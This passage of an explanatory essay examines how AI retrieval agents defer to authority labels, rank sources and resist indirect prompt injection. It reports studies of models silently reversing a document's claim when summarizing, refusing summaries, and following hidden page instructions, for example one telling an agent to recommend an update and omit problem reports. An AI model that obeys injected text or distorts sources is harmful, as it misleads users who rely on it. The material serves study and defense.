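where $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ points along $v$. If one mechanism produced both kinds of deference, removing either direction should weaken both by similar amounts.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
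|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source or user direction mainly affected the matching kind of deference. OLMo-3.1 fits the pattern less well, because removing its source direction weakened agreement with users slightly more than removing its user direction did. As a control, the researchers removed a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona, which changed the results by less than 3 points in those three models. In OLMo-2, the same control reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the researchers drew no conclusion about that model.

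The source and user directions are distinct but nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, while a small remaining part encodes who. When they shifted the activations from the source's pattern toward the user's without changing the prompt, the gap between deference to the source and deference to the user shrank by 55 to 61 percent.

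A model that has learned not to flatter its user can still defer to a bad source, so developers need to test for both problems.

Retrieval agents usually encounter authority labels inside documents. Kumar and Chopra found that four open-weight models gave the wrong answer 83 to 98 percent of the time when the endorsement was in a separate note and 41 to 70 percent when it was in a block of retrieved text, a weaker but still strong effect. They wrote the documents into the prompt themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would find such a page.

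### Steering a model away from deference

If a direction controls deference, developers might be able to reduce deference by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. The two studies of graded expertise, which share two authors, reached different conclusions about whether this works.

Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without mentioning either one. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two styles, then subtracted that average from its activations while it answered. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the subtraction moved accuracy back toward its level without an endorsement.

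Joswin and colleagues measured how the physician's hint changed the model's activations on each question. Adding that change when the model answered the same question without the hint reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the answer flips. Adding the average change across all questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no better than a random direction. They conclude that simple steering can't fix deference to authority, because the signal differs from question to question.

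The experiments may not contradict each other. Each change that Joswin and colleagues measured probably included the option letter in the hint. Averaging over questions with different letters would cancel the letters out, leaving the model with no particular answer to switch to. Mammen and colleagues didn't need a letter because they were trying to weaken deference. Kumar and Chopra's results fit this explanation. Their questions had only one wrong option, and adding an averaged direction flipped 16 to 59 percent of correct answers in four of five models, even without a note in the prompt.

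Joswin and colleagues also argue that the hint erases the correct answer inside the model. They trained small classifiers to identify the correct option from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions that Gemma-2-9B got wrong after the physician's hint, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent in the late layers. "Erases" may be too strong, because in the diabetes example the model still worked out the right medical facts and then picked an option that contradicted them.

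Removing an averaged authority direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7 to 5.2 percent in Kumar and Chopra's tests. It helped three other models less and hardly changed Gemma-4. Some of the corrected answers were doubtful. For example, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then added the correct year after a marker, and the scoring software counted this as correct. The researchers also did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, which is a more serious problem for retrieval agents.

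### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

A document's format can act as an authority label even if the text never mentions verification or rank. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the material included real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding in the esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

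HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* gives the exact rates. With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1 percent of prompts based on discharge notes and 8.9 percent of those based on social media. The rate across all the material was 31.7 percent.

The comparison suggests that models trust hospital notes more than Reddit posts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the source because the two kinds of text contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated common myths, which models had probably seen corrected during training. The recommendations added to the hospital notes were new and appeared among true statements about a patient. To measure that effect, researchers would have to put the same claim in both kinds of text.

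Some framings made the models less likely to accept a claim. When the prompt included the argument that a claim was true because many people believed it, the acceptance rate fell from 31.7 to 11.9 percent.

The models are also fairly old. OpenAI released the most resistant one, GPT-4o, in 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current medical advice from AI. But Kumar and Chopra found that the newer GPT-5.4 still defers to authority labels.

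### Tool results and plain text

An agent receives much of its information as tool results, so the "tool" marking could act as an authority label. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to say whether an item's code was AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain. Bronder had invented the codes, so the model had no correct answer to give up, and the studies measure only which unsupported claims it would accept.

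| Where the false code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain text announced in advance | Not tested | Not tested | 60 of 60 |

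The first two studies compared a tool result with a passing statement by the assistant, in a task that told the model to retrieve a record. That design may explain why the tool result seemed to have special authority. In the third study, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model did not adopt the false code more often from the tool result than from the plain text, a comparison Bronder had registered.

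This null result doesn't show that the two channels are equal, because the model adopted the false code from plain text every time and a tool result could not have raised that rate. It does show that the model didn't need the tool marking to adopt the code. The model may simply have used whichever record the task specified.

The "unchecked" marking didn't help either. The model accepted one more false code with the marking than without it, and when the record was right, its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The samples are small, and Bronder changed several other parts of the record at the same time. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a warning label will make a model discount only the false claims.

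In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. But the instructions differed from those in the other studies, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

### When following the label makes sense

The experimenters made up the endorsements without telling any of these models. Bronder notes that adopting a false code in his task may be "competent task compliance", since the prompt supplied the record and asked for the code in it. A user who gives an agent a verified source usually wants the agent to rely on it, especially when the agent can't check the claim.

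Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, provide figures that support this objection. They gave four models difficult multiple-choice questions in five languages. The models answered 49.9 percent correctly when the prompt contained an irrelevant extra sentence, 84.9 percent when it said that a subject expert had chosen the right option, and 30.0 percent when it said that an expert had chosen a wrong one. If the expert is right with probability $r$, the endorsement therefore raises average accuracy when

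$$84.9r + 30.0(1-r) > 49.9$$

This holds for any $r$ above about 0.36. Most real experts would easily exceed that, so a model that ignored them would usually do worse.

A source must be right much more often to help with questions that a model can already answer. GPT-5.4 answered 92.1 percent of Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions correctly without a note and 50.6 percent with a wrong one. Even if correct notes raised its score to 100 percent, the source would have to be right at least 84 percent of the time for the notes to help on average. For Grok-4.20, the figure is 89 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for questions that the model is least likely to answer correctly on its own.

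A model that deferred sensibly would also respond to evidence of reliability. Ravikiran and Vohra tested this by telling the models how often the source was correct. The table shows how often each model chose the source's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without help.

| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
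| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma and Claude gave more weight to the source with the better record, as they should. GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished between the sources, and Qwen followed the worst one about as often as the best. All four followed the unnamed expert more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90 percent. An expert could be more reliable than that, but the prompt gave no evidence of it. The label is weak evidence, because anyone can type "subject expert" or "verified", including an attacker.

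Users who want an agent to follow a source may still want to know when it disagrees. In the trivia tests, the models often presented the source's false answer as plain fact. The tests left them little room to mention a disagreement, since Kumar and Chopra asked for one short sentence and Ravikiran and Vohra asked for a single letter. An agent writing a normal answer can say that the source names Saturn but that its own knowledge suggests Uranus.

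Models can also err in the opposite direction, by changing what a source says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. Each document had one version that agreed with the model's beliefs and another that contradicted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99 percent of the agreeing versions but only 66.7 percent of the contradicting ones. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, it often refused to write a summary, which the user can at least see. One version of Tulu-3-70B reversed the document's claim without saying so in 46.9 percent of its summaries on those topics.

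If the woman in the update case asks what the maker's page says, the agent should report the assurance even if it doubts it.

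## Source rankings written in by designers

Developers can build their own source ranking into an agent instead of relying on whatever ranking the model picked up in training. This is most clearly useful when the page that best matches a question belongs to a seller. Researchers at Simon Fraser University have reported that chatbots sent users to private stem-cell clinics. A clinic that sells an unproven treatment has an incentive to publish a page naming the disease, the treatment and the price, because patients search for those words. A regulator's general warning about such clinics may contain none of them. Software that ranks pages only by how well they match the query would put the clinic first, and most patients couldn't tell that the ranking was wrong.

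To solve this problem, the designer needs a rule that ranks regulators and published research above the clinic specifically on whether the treatment works. A rule that favored official sources in general wouldn't do this, because the clinic is an official source on its own services. It sets its prices and knows which treatments it offers.

Designers can put a source ranking in the list of sites the agent may search, in the formula that orders the results, or in the agent's prompt. Model developers also publish general principles about what a model should treat as true.

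### Closed lists and curated collections

The strictest kind of ranking is an allowlist, a closed list of the only sources the agent may use. OpenAI, for example, offers developers domain filters that work this way. Some institutions go further and have the agent search only a curated corpus, a collection of documents they have chosen and checked themselves.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a service that answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The University of Iceland was preparing to relaunch the service before a referendum on August 29, 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and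 once by searching the web. Five students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once.

| Result | Curated corpus | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reviews that found the answer publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
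| The same, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The figures for flagged sources can't be compared fairly, because reviewers could flag the service's own articles only as out of date, but they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web figure is still worrying. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and the most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. Most flags came from a single reviewer, and too few answers had two reviewers to show how often reviewers agree.

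The curated corpus did worse overall mainly because its articles were more than a decade old and often didn't cover the subject. When they did, the answers were usually good. In 87 percent of the reviews that found a curated answer had failed to address the question, the agent had said in its answer that the service's material was insufficient. The failures of web search were harder for a citizen to notice, because answers with a flagged source addressed the question and read about as well as the others.

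In the update case, a closed list might fail less visibly. Suppose the designer allows only the maker's own pages, and one of them says the update is safe. The agent will repeat that claim because it has found an answer. Even an agent that admits when its approved sources have no answer can still pass on their errors.

A list of domains also treats each website as a single source. Vísir, an Icelandic news site that 61 percent of the public consider politically independent, drew eight flags from the reviewers. Every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. With a list of domains, a designer can't block these pieces without also blocking the newsroom's reporting.

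### A multiplier in the search step

Instead of excluding weak sources, a designer can mark them down. Search software often represents the query and each document as a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. A reliability prior, written $\lambda$, is a weight that the designer gives to each type of source in advance. The software multiplies the two:

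$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \lambda(\text{source})$$

Suppose the designer gives official pages a weight of 1.0 and forum posts a weight of 0.6. The maker's page has a similarity of 0.60 to the woman's question, and a forum post about lost files has a similarity of 0.85. The page scores 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.60, and the post scores 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. The page ranks first, although the post matches the question much better.

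This can have nearly the same effect as a closed list, though it looks gentler. A forum post must be more than 1.0/0.6, or about 1.67, times as similar to the question as an official page to rank above it. Since similarity can't exceed 1, no forum post can outrank an official page with a similarity of 0.60 or more. If the maker has several pages about the update and the agent reads only the first few results, the agent may never see the forum thread.

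Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a multiplier on 120 health documents. They set the weights by judgment:

| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organization | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
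| AI-generated | 0.30 |

With these weights, a government page with a similarity above 0.44 ranks above any user's post. The weights also differ from the reliabilities in the odds formula. A weight of 0.40 only makes a document harder to find, whereas a source that was right 40 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions would be evidence against whatever it claimed.

For each of ten queries, the software took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. The average share of relevant documents among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 out of 50 across all ten queries. Ten queries are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers ran no significance test.

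The researchers counted a document as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source. The weights were based on source type, not topic, so they can only have produced the gain because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from the highly weighted types. In a collection where users wrote most of the relevant material, such as reports of a new software fault, the same weights could push relevant documents out of the top five.

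The researchers had also written ten misleading documents that closely matched the queries and given them the two low-weighted labels "user-generated" and "AI-generated". This should have been an easy case for the multiplier, but the number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 16 to 14 over all ten queries. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that in the last two cases the weights pushed down harmless documents from weak sources, which let a misleading one move up. They also note that an attacker who gave a false document a trusted label would avoid the penalty entirely. Even leaving off the label would help the attacker a little, since AI-generated text has a lower weight than text of unknown origin.

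An optional step in their system shows how a false document could also gain weight from the company it keeps. The software finds the three documents most similar to each candidate and adds a tenth of their combined weight, adjusted for similarity. Suppose an AI-generated text imitates three government pages so closely that its similarity to each is 0.9. Its weight becomes

$$0.30 + 0.10 \times 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.90 = 0.54$$

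No weight can exceed 1, so the real pages' advantage shrinks from 3:1 to less than 2:1. The step made little difference in the test, but it would reward the kind of imitation an attacker is likely to attempt.

Another option is to adjust the weights after each query, raising them for source types that supplied relevant documents. A type that never reaches the top five gets no adjustment, so if the designer sets its initial weight too low, the system may never collect the evidence to correct it.

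### A sentence in the prompt

The easiest way to rank sources is to tell the model which ones to prefer. The Icelandic service did this for its web searches with a prompt that listed trusted domains and told the model to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Reviewers still flagged at least one source in 35 percent of the web answers they read.

To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues had the model answer the questions again with and without the prompt's instructions on choosing sources. The share of its citations that went to the listed domains was 21 percent with the instructions and 12 percent without them. These figures measure how closely the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources, because a domain missing from the list isn't necessarily untrustworthy.

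A small technical change may have affected the model's choice of sources as much as the list did. In the original web answers, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the later experiment, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same and the prompt was nearly identical, but the researchers had changed the format in which the model returned its citations, and they ran the experiment on different days. A developer who tests an agent's choice of sources therefore needs to repeat the test after changing anything else in the system.

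A prompt can also rank retrieved documents against the model's own memory. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two such policies in *RAG-Stress*. The strict policy made the documents the primary source of truth even when they seemed mistaken, while the soft policy let the model override them with what it already knew. The researchers first asked each of 15 systems a set of questions without documents. They then supplied a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often a system that had been right switched to that answer. In one example, a model read a passage altered to support *Uncharted*. It kept its correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, under the soft policy but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

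The table shows the results for one set of trivia questions. The last column compares accuracy on all the questions when the passages were unaltered.

| Systems | Misled, strict policy | Misled, soft policy | Effect of the strict policy on accuracy with unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an online service | 21.9% | 9.8% | −0.1 points |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | +0.5 points |
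| Four agents with special training in search | 48.0% | 37.6% | −0.2 points |

Across three sets of questions, the strict policy misled the systems 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often on average. An increase was expected, since the policy told them to believe the documents, but they used correct documents about equally well under either policy. In a test on 500 questions with two small models, Zhou and colleagues found no clear improvement from the strict policy when a model's memory was wrong and the document was right.

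The search agents were the easiest to mislead under both policies, perhaps because their training had rewarded them for using what they found. The comparison doesn't establish this, since the groups also differ in other ways.

The soft policy has an advantage on trivia questions because models have seen many of the answers in training. A shop's assistant that answers questions about refunds, however, needs to follow the shop's current policy even if the model remembers an older one. The shop's document is the final authority on refunds, so a strict instruction is appropriate there. The same instruction becomes a problem when it also covers claims that the document merely reports, such as whether a product is safe. A better prompt for the update case would tell the agent to take version numbers and support dates from the maker, and to also look for users' experiences when the question is whether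 an update does damage.

### Who makes the lists

A designer who wants to rank thousands of websites will probably use someone else's judgments. Wikipedia's editors maintain a public table of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They describe some as generally reliable and others as generally unreliable, and advise against citing a few at all. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, and editors can reopen the question. Some entries rate parts of a publication separately. For example, the editors consider articles by *Forbes* staff generally reliable, but not those by outside contributors.

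Wikipedia's editors rate sources by whether an encyclopedia should cite them. They generally reject forum posts, which makes sense for an encyclopedia that summarizes what others have already checked. An agent that adopted the same rule would discard the first forum posts about lost files, which appear before any journalist has written about the problem.

Companies also sell ratings. At NewsGuard, journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. In a 2023 paper, *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found that most of them correlated highly. That agreement may reassure a designer who worries that such scores reflect little more than the rater's politics. The researchers also combined the six sets into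 one covering 11,520 domains.

The high correlation between raters suggests that the choice of rater will not usually reverse the ranking. But raters can broadly agree across the whole range, from respected newspapers to sites that invent stories, and still disagree a good deal about sources of similar quality, where an agent most needs help. Raters who look for the same outward signs of good journalism may also make the same mistakes. And ratings of news sites are little use for deciding whether to trust a software maker or its customers.

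For narrower subjects, a designer may have to rely on a much less well-supported list. The Icelandic service took its trusted domains from a website that a doctoral student had built with a language model's help to track the referendum debate. Reviewers flagged about 10 percent of the 84 citations to the website itself. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the choices made in building it could have carried over into their own system.

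They also worry about the power a list gives to whoever maintains it. A public body that decides which sources its agent may use is making editorial decisions on behalf of citizens, who never see what it left out. Reviewers who flag bad citations won't notice these omissions either. The researchers discovered that RÚV was missing, for example, only because they counted the outlets the agent cited. They suggest disclosing why an agent relied on a source, having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose the domains for a search. Letting users choose avoids central control but offers little protection to the patient in the stem-cell example, who may trust the clinic more than the regulator.

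### An instruction that protected an owner

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval.

Unlike an ordinary authority ranking, the instruction selected sources by their conclusions. It would exclude any source that criticized Musk and admit any that praised him, whether the source was a careful newspaper or an anonymous account. In the odds formula, this amounts to deleting every source on one side before doing the calculation. Reading more pages could not then lead the agent to that side's conclusion.

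A designer can produce a similar result with a less obvious rule. A company that limited its assistant to the company's own pages would keep out complaints about its updates without mentioning complaints, and could defend the rule as a precaution against misinformation. An auditor could test a rule by asking whether it would still apply if a source's conclusion changed. A rule against unsigned posts passes this test because it excludes anonymous praise as well as anonymous criticism, while the Grok instruction fails it. The company's rule also passes but still protects the company, so the auditor would also need to ask whom the excluded sources tend to criticize.

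If Babuschkin's explanation is correct, a single employee's edit was enough to add the instruction, and Musk need not have asked for it. Users noticed the instruction partly because it was written in plain words. The same preference built into search weights or training data would have been much harder to find.

### Rules and judgment in the published specifications

A developer can train a model to judge sources instead of ranking particular ones for it. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic discusses the general choice between rules and judgment. It says rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate, but they can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly leads to bad results when they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgment. It considers rules most useful when errors would have severe consequences,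 when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

Retrieval agents often meet all three conditions. A wrong dose can kill, models abandon correct answers when a note claims to come from a verified source, and anyone who knows an agent can be persuaded to trust a page has a reason to try. This supports firm rules for some tasks, such as taking drug doses only from approved references, but not one ranking for every question.

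Anthropic also warns that training on a narrow rule can change a model's wider character. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't benefit the person, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about meeting that person's needs. Training a model always to repeat the official position could plausibly have the same effect.

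Under the constitution, Claude should match its confidence in beliefs about the world to the evidence and reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Together with the constitution's advice on when to trust tools and websites, this makes a source's standing depend on evidence. An official body will usually deserve a lot of weight, but its status alone doesn't prove it right. The drawback is that the model must judge how much weight an agency deserves without a set figure, and a model that overestimates its own judgment could use the principle to dismiss an agency that was right.

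In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to ensure that its factual claims are correct. When the model isn't confident enough, it should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should fill gaps from "trusted external sources", such as file searches and web browsing. These are ways of finding sources, so the phrase doesn't specify which results to trust.

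In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire another firm, and neither company has confirmed a reason. OpenAI wants the model to describe what reports suggest and add that there is no official confirmation. It rejects an answer that dismisses the question as speculation just because Acme never stated its reason. The lack of an official statement doesn't justify withholding the other evidence.

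Another example asks for the population of Paraguay. The preferred answer uses a web search and gives about 6.97 million for January 2025, citing Worldometer, a statistics website that draws on United Nations data. The rejected answer gives 6.11 million from the 2022 national census, with a comment that this knowledge is likely out of date. But the first figure is 14 percent higher than the second, and a country's population rarely grows that much in under three years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the sources. A model that learned from this example to prefer the newer number would miss that disagreement. A careful answer would give both figures and explain that the census figure is a count and the Worldometer figure is an estimate.

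OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. In the update case, the agent should therefore mention the forum reports even if it thinks the update is probably safe, because they might lead the woman to back up her files first.

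These passages describe the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it. A later update to the document, dated August 18, 2026, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This also matters for retrieval, since a user who asks why a software update deleted her files is assuming that it did.

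### Making an agent show its weights

Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, place more emphasis on letting others check an agent's judgment. They want an agent to be able to tell established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, explain why experts disagree about a question, and recognize when experts firmly agree despite a loud fringe. To do this, an agent must understand the state of a debate, which a list of approved sources doesn't provide.

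They also propose that an agent should, on request, produce an audit trail showing which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion fail. With the invented numbers used earlier and prior odds of 1 to 1, an agent could report that the maker's page multiplies the odds of safety by 19, that three independent posts together divide them by 12.7, and that a fourth would make "unsafe" the more likely answer. A user who knew that two of the posts came from the same person could then correct the calculation.

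Current models don't calculate their answers this way, so the weights they report may not be the ones that influenced them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story about an answer that was already determined. They suggest something like Shapley values, a method from game theory that measures a contributor's share by averaging the difference it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. For an agent, this would mean rerunning the question with each combination of sources. That is manageable with four sources, which have 16 combinations, but ten have 1,024. A quicker check is to remove one source at a time. If the answer doesn't change when the forum thread is removed, the agent's claim to have weighed it heavily is doubtful, although another source might have supplied the same information.

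Such records become more necessary when agents get their information from other agents. Marchal and colleagues propose that each agent should log the exact question it asked another and receive a signed reply summarizing the other agent's sources and how it weighted them. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs and might find that only one had read the forum thread. That would be more useful than knowing which agent has the better reputation. The logs wouldn't settle the dispute, though, because the third agent would still need its own way of weighing the maker against the forum.

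They also want agents to check the chain of digital signatures that records who created and altered a document, and to warn the user or refuse to continue when the chain is broken. They acknowledge that such records could expose people to surveillance. The records could also hurt sources who have good reasons to hide their identity. An agent that distrusted unsigned text would have given less weight to the Theranos employee who wrote to regulators under an invented name.

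Marchal and colleagues suggest that members of a society who can't agree on standards of evidence might still agree on procedures. Knowledge systems should be transparent, accountable and open to revision, and no single entity should own them. Wikipedia's table comes fairly close to this, unlike a company's private search weights. But good procedures and an unbroken chain of signatures can only establish where a claim came from and how an agent used it. A signature on the maker's page would prove that the maker had promised the update was safe, but the update could still be unsafe.

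## Injected instructions in trusted places

Even if a signature proves that the maker wrote its support page, the page may contain text meant for the agent instead of the woman. Suppose it includes a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend the update and leave out any reports of problems. An agent that obeyed would mislead her, even if everything else on the page were true. The instruction would be an indirect prompt injection, because its author has no right to direct her agent.

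### Why text on a page can act as a command

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, on a simulated search engine running GPT-4, they put the injected text in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, so the attack involved a trusted place from the start.

Injected instructions work because the developer's instructions and the retrieved text reach the model in one stream. A well-built web shop stores a customer's review in a field that its software only displays, so a command typed into the review does nothing. A language model has no such field, only labels that mark which text came from a tool. The model has to learn in training what those labels mean, and it can still treat a sentence in a search result as a request.

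### How common injections are

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The pages were about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about the attack, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

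The count is a minimum because the search could miss injections with unusual wording or in languages other than English, and it couldn't detect a site that shows them only to AI agents. Of the injections found, 87 percent were invisible to a human reader, so the woman could open the page herself and see nothing wrong.

Most of these injections seem to come from site owners trying to fend off automated visitors. More than half were instructions for the AI to produce garbage or otherwise corrupt its output, and thousands of others were objections to content reuse or attempts to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, page or person, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

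The injections also seldom worked. The researchers gave 13 models 100 pages with different injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the evidence that somebody hid the injection. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9 percent for plain text and 1.1 percent for a format that preserved the page's structure and showed what was visible.

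These figures are weak evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker. Many of the injections were crude. The models could also only write a summary, so the test didn't measure what happens when an agent can send email or install software. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it.

### The instruction hierarchy

One defense is to train models to rank instructions by who gave them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024). An instruction's rank depends on the kind of message that contains it, with system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, so it should follow the user over an instruction injected into a tool result.

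OpenAI's version is the chain of command in its Model Spec. OpenAI describes a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Collect the instructions in the Model Spec itself and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Treat any instructions in tool results, attachments, images and quoted text as information, unless a valid instruction gives them authority.
3. Drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, that a later one at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.
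4. Follow the rest.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it isn't spam. The correct answer is yes. The note has no authority over the model, but it is evidence of spam, because an honest commenter would have little reason to include it.

Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment than a fixed order of levels would. Claude's constitution uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. *Claude's new constitution* lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude should give each an appropriate amount of trust and weight. Third parties in a conversation are not principals, although Claude should consider their interests. The author of a web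 page is in a similar position, since Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions in search results as information.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, including that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. That could easily happen with injections. If the commands in its training examples appeared mostly on disreputable pages, a model might learn to distrust those pages without learning that commands on reputable pages have no authority either.

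### What happens with more levels

An agent may need more than three or four levels of authority. A company's coding agent, for example, might receive instructions from the company, a team, a project and several tools. To test whether models could keep track of so many levels, Zhang, Li and colleagues put up to 12 in a single message. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model to follow the higher-ranked one whenever two conflicted. About half of the 853 tasks involved writing code under conflicting style rules, and the rest came from the work of 46 kinds of agent.

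| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |

By comparison, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored above 99 percent on tests with two levels. But the new test's scoring was much stricter, because a model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that should have prevailed. The coding tasks had six such style rules on average, so a model that followed each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would pass at most $0.9^6$, or 53 percent, of them.

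GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5 percent with no reasoning to 60.9 percent with the most reasoning. But some errors were unrelated to the difficulty of the task. When the researchers changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, which should make no difference, five of six models switched between passing and failing on 8 to 17 percent of coding tasks.

Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the model, and the numbers that showed each instruction's rank were always correct. An agent that had to work out the rank of every page it read would have a harder job.

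### Whom to believe and whom to obey

An agent uses a source ranking to help decide whom to believe and an instruction hierarchy to decide whom to obey. It confuses the two if it obeys a command because the command appears on a respected page. It is then treating evidence of the publisher's accuracy as permission for the publisher to give orders, and even a perfect record of accuracy doesn't give that permission.

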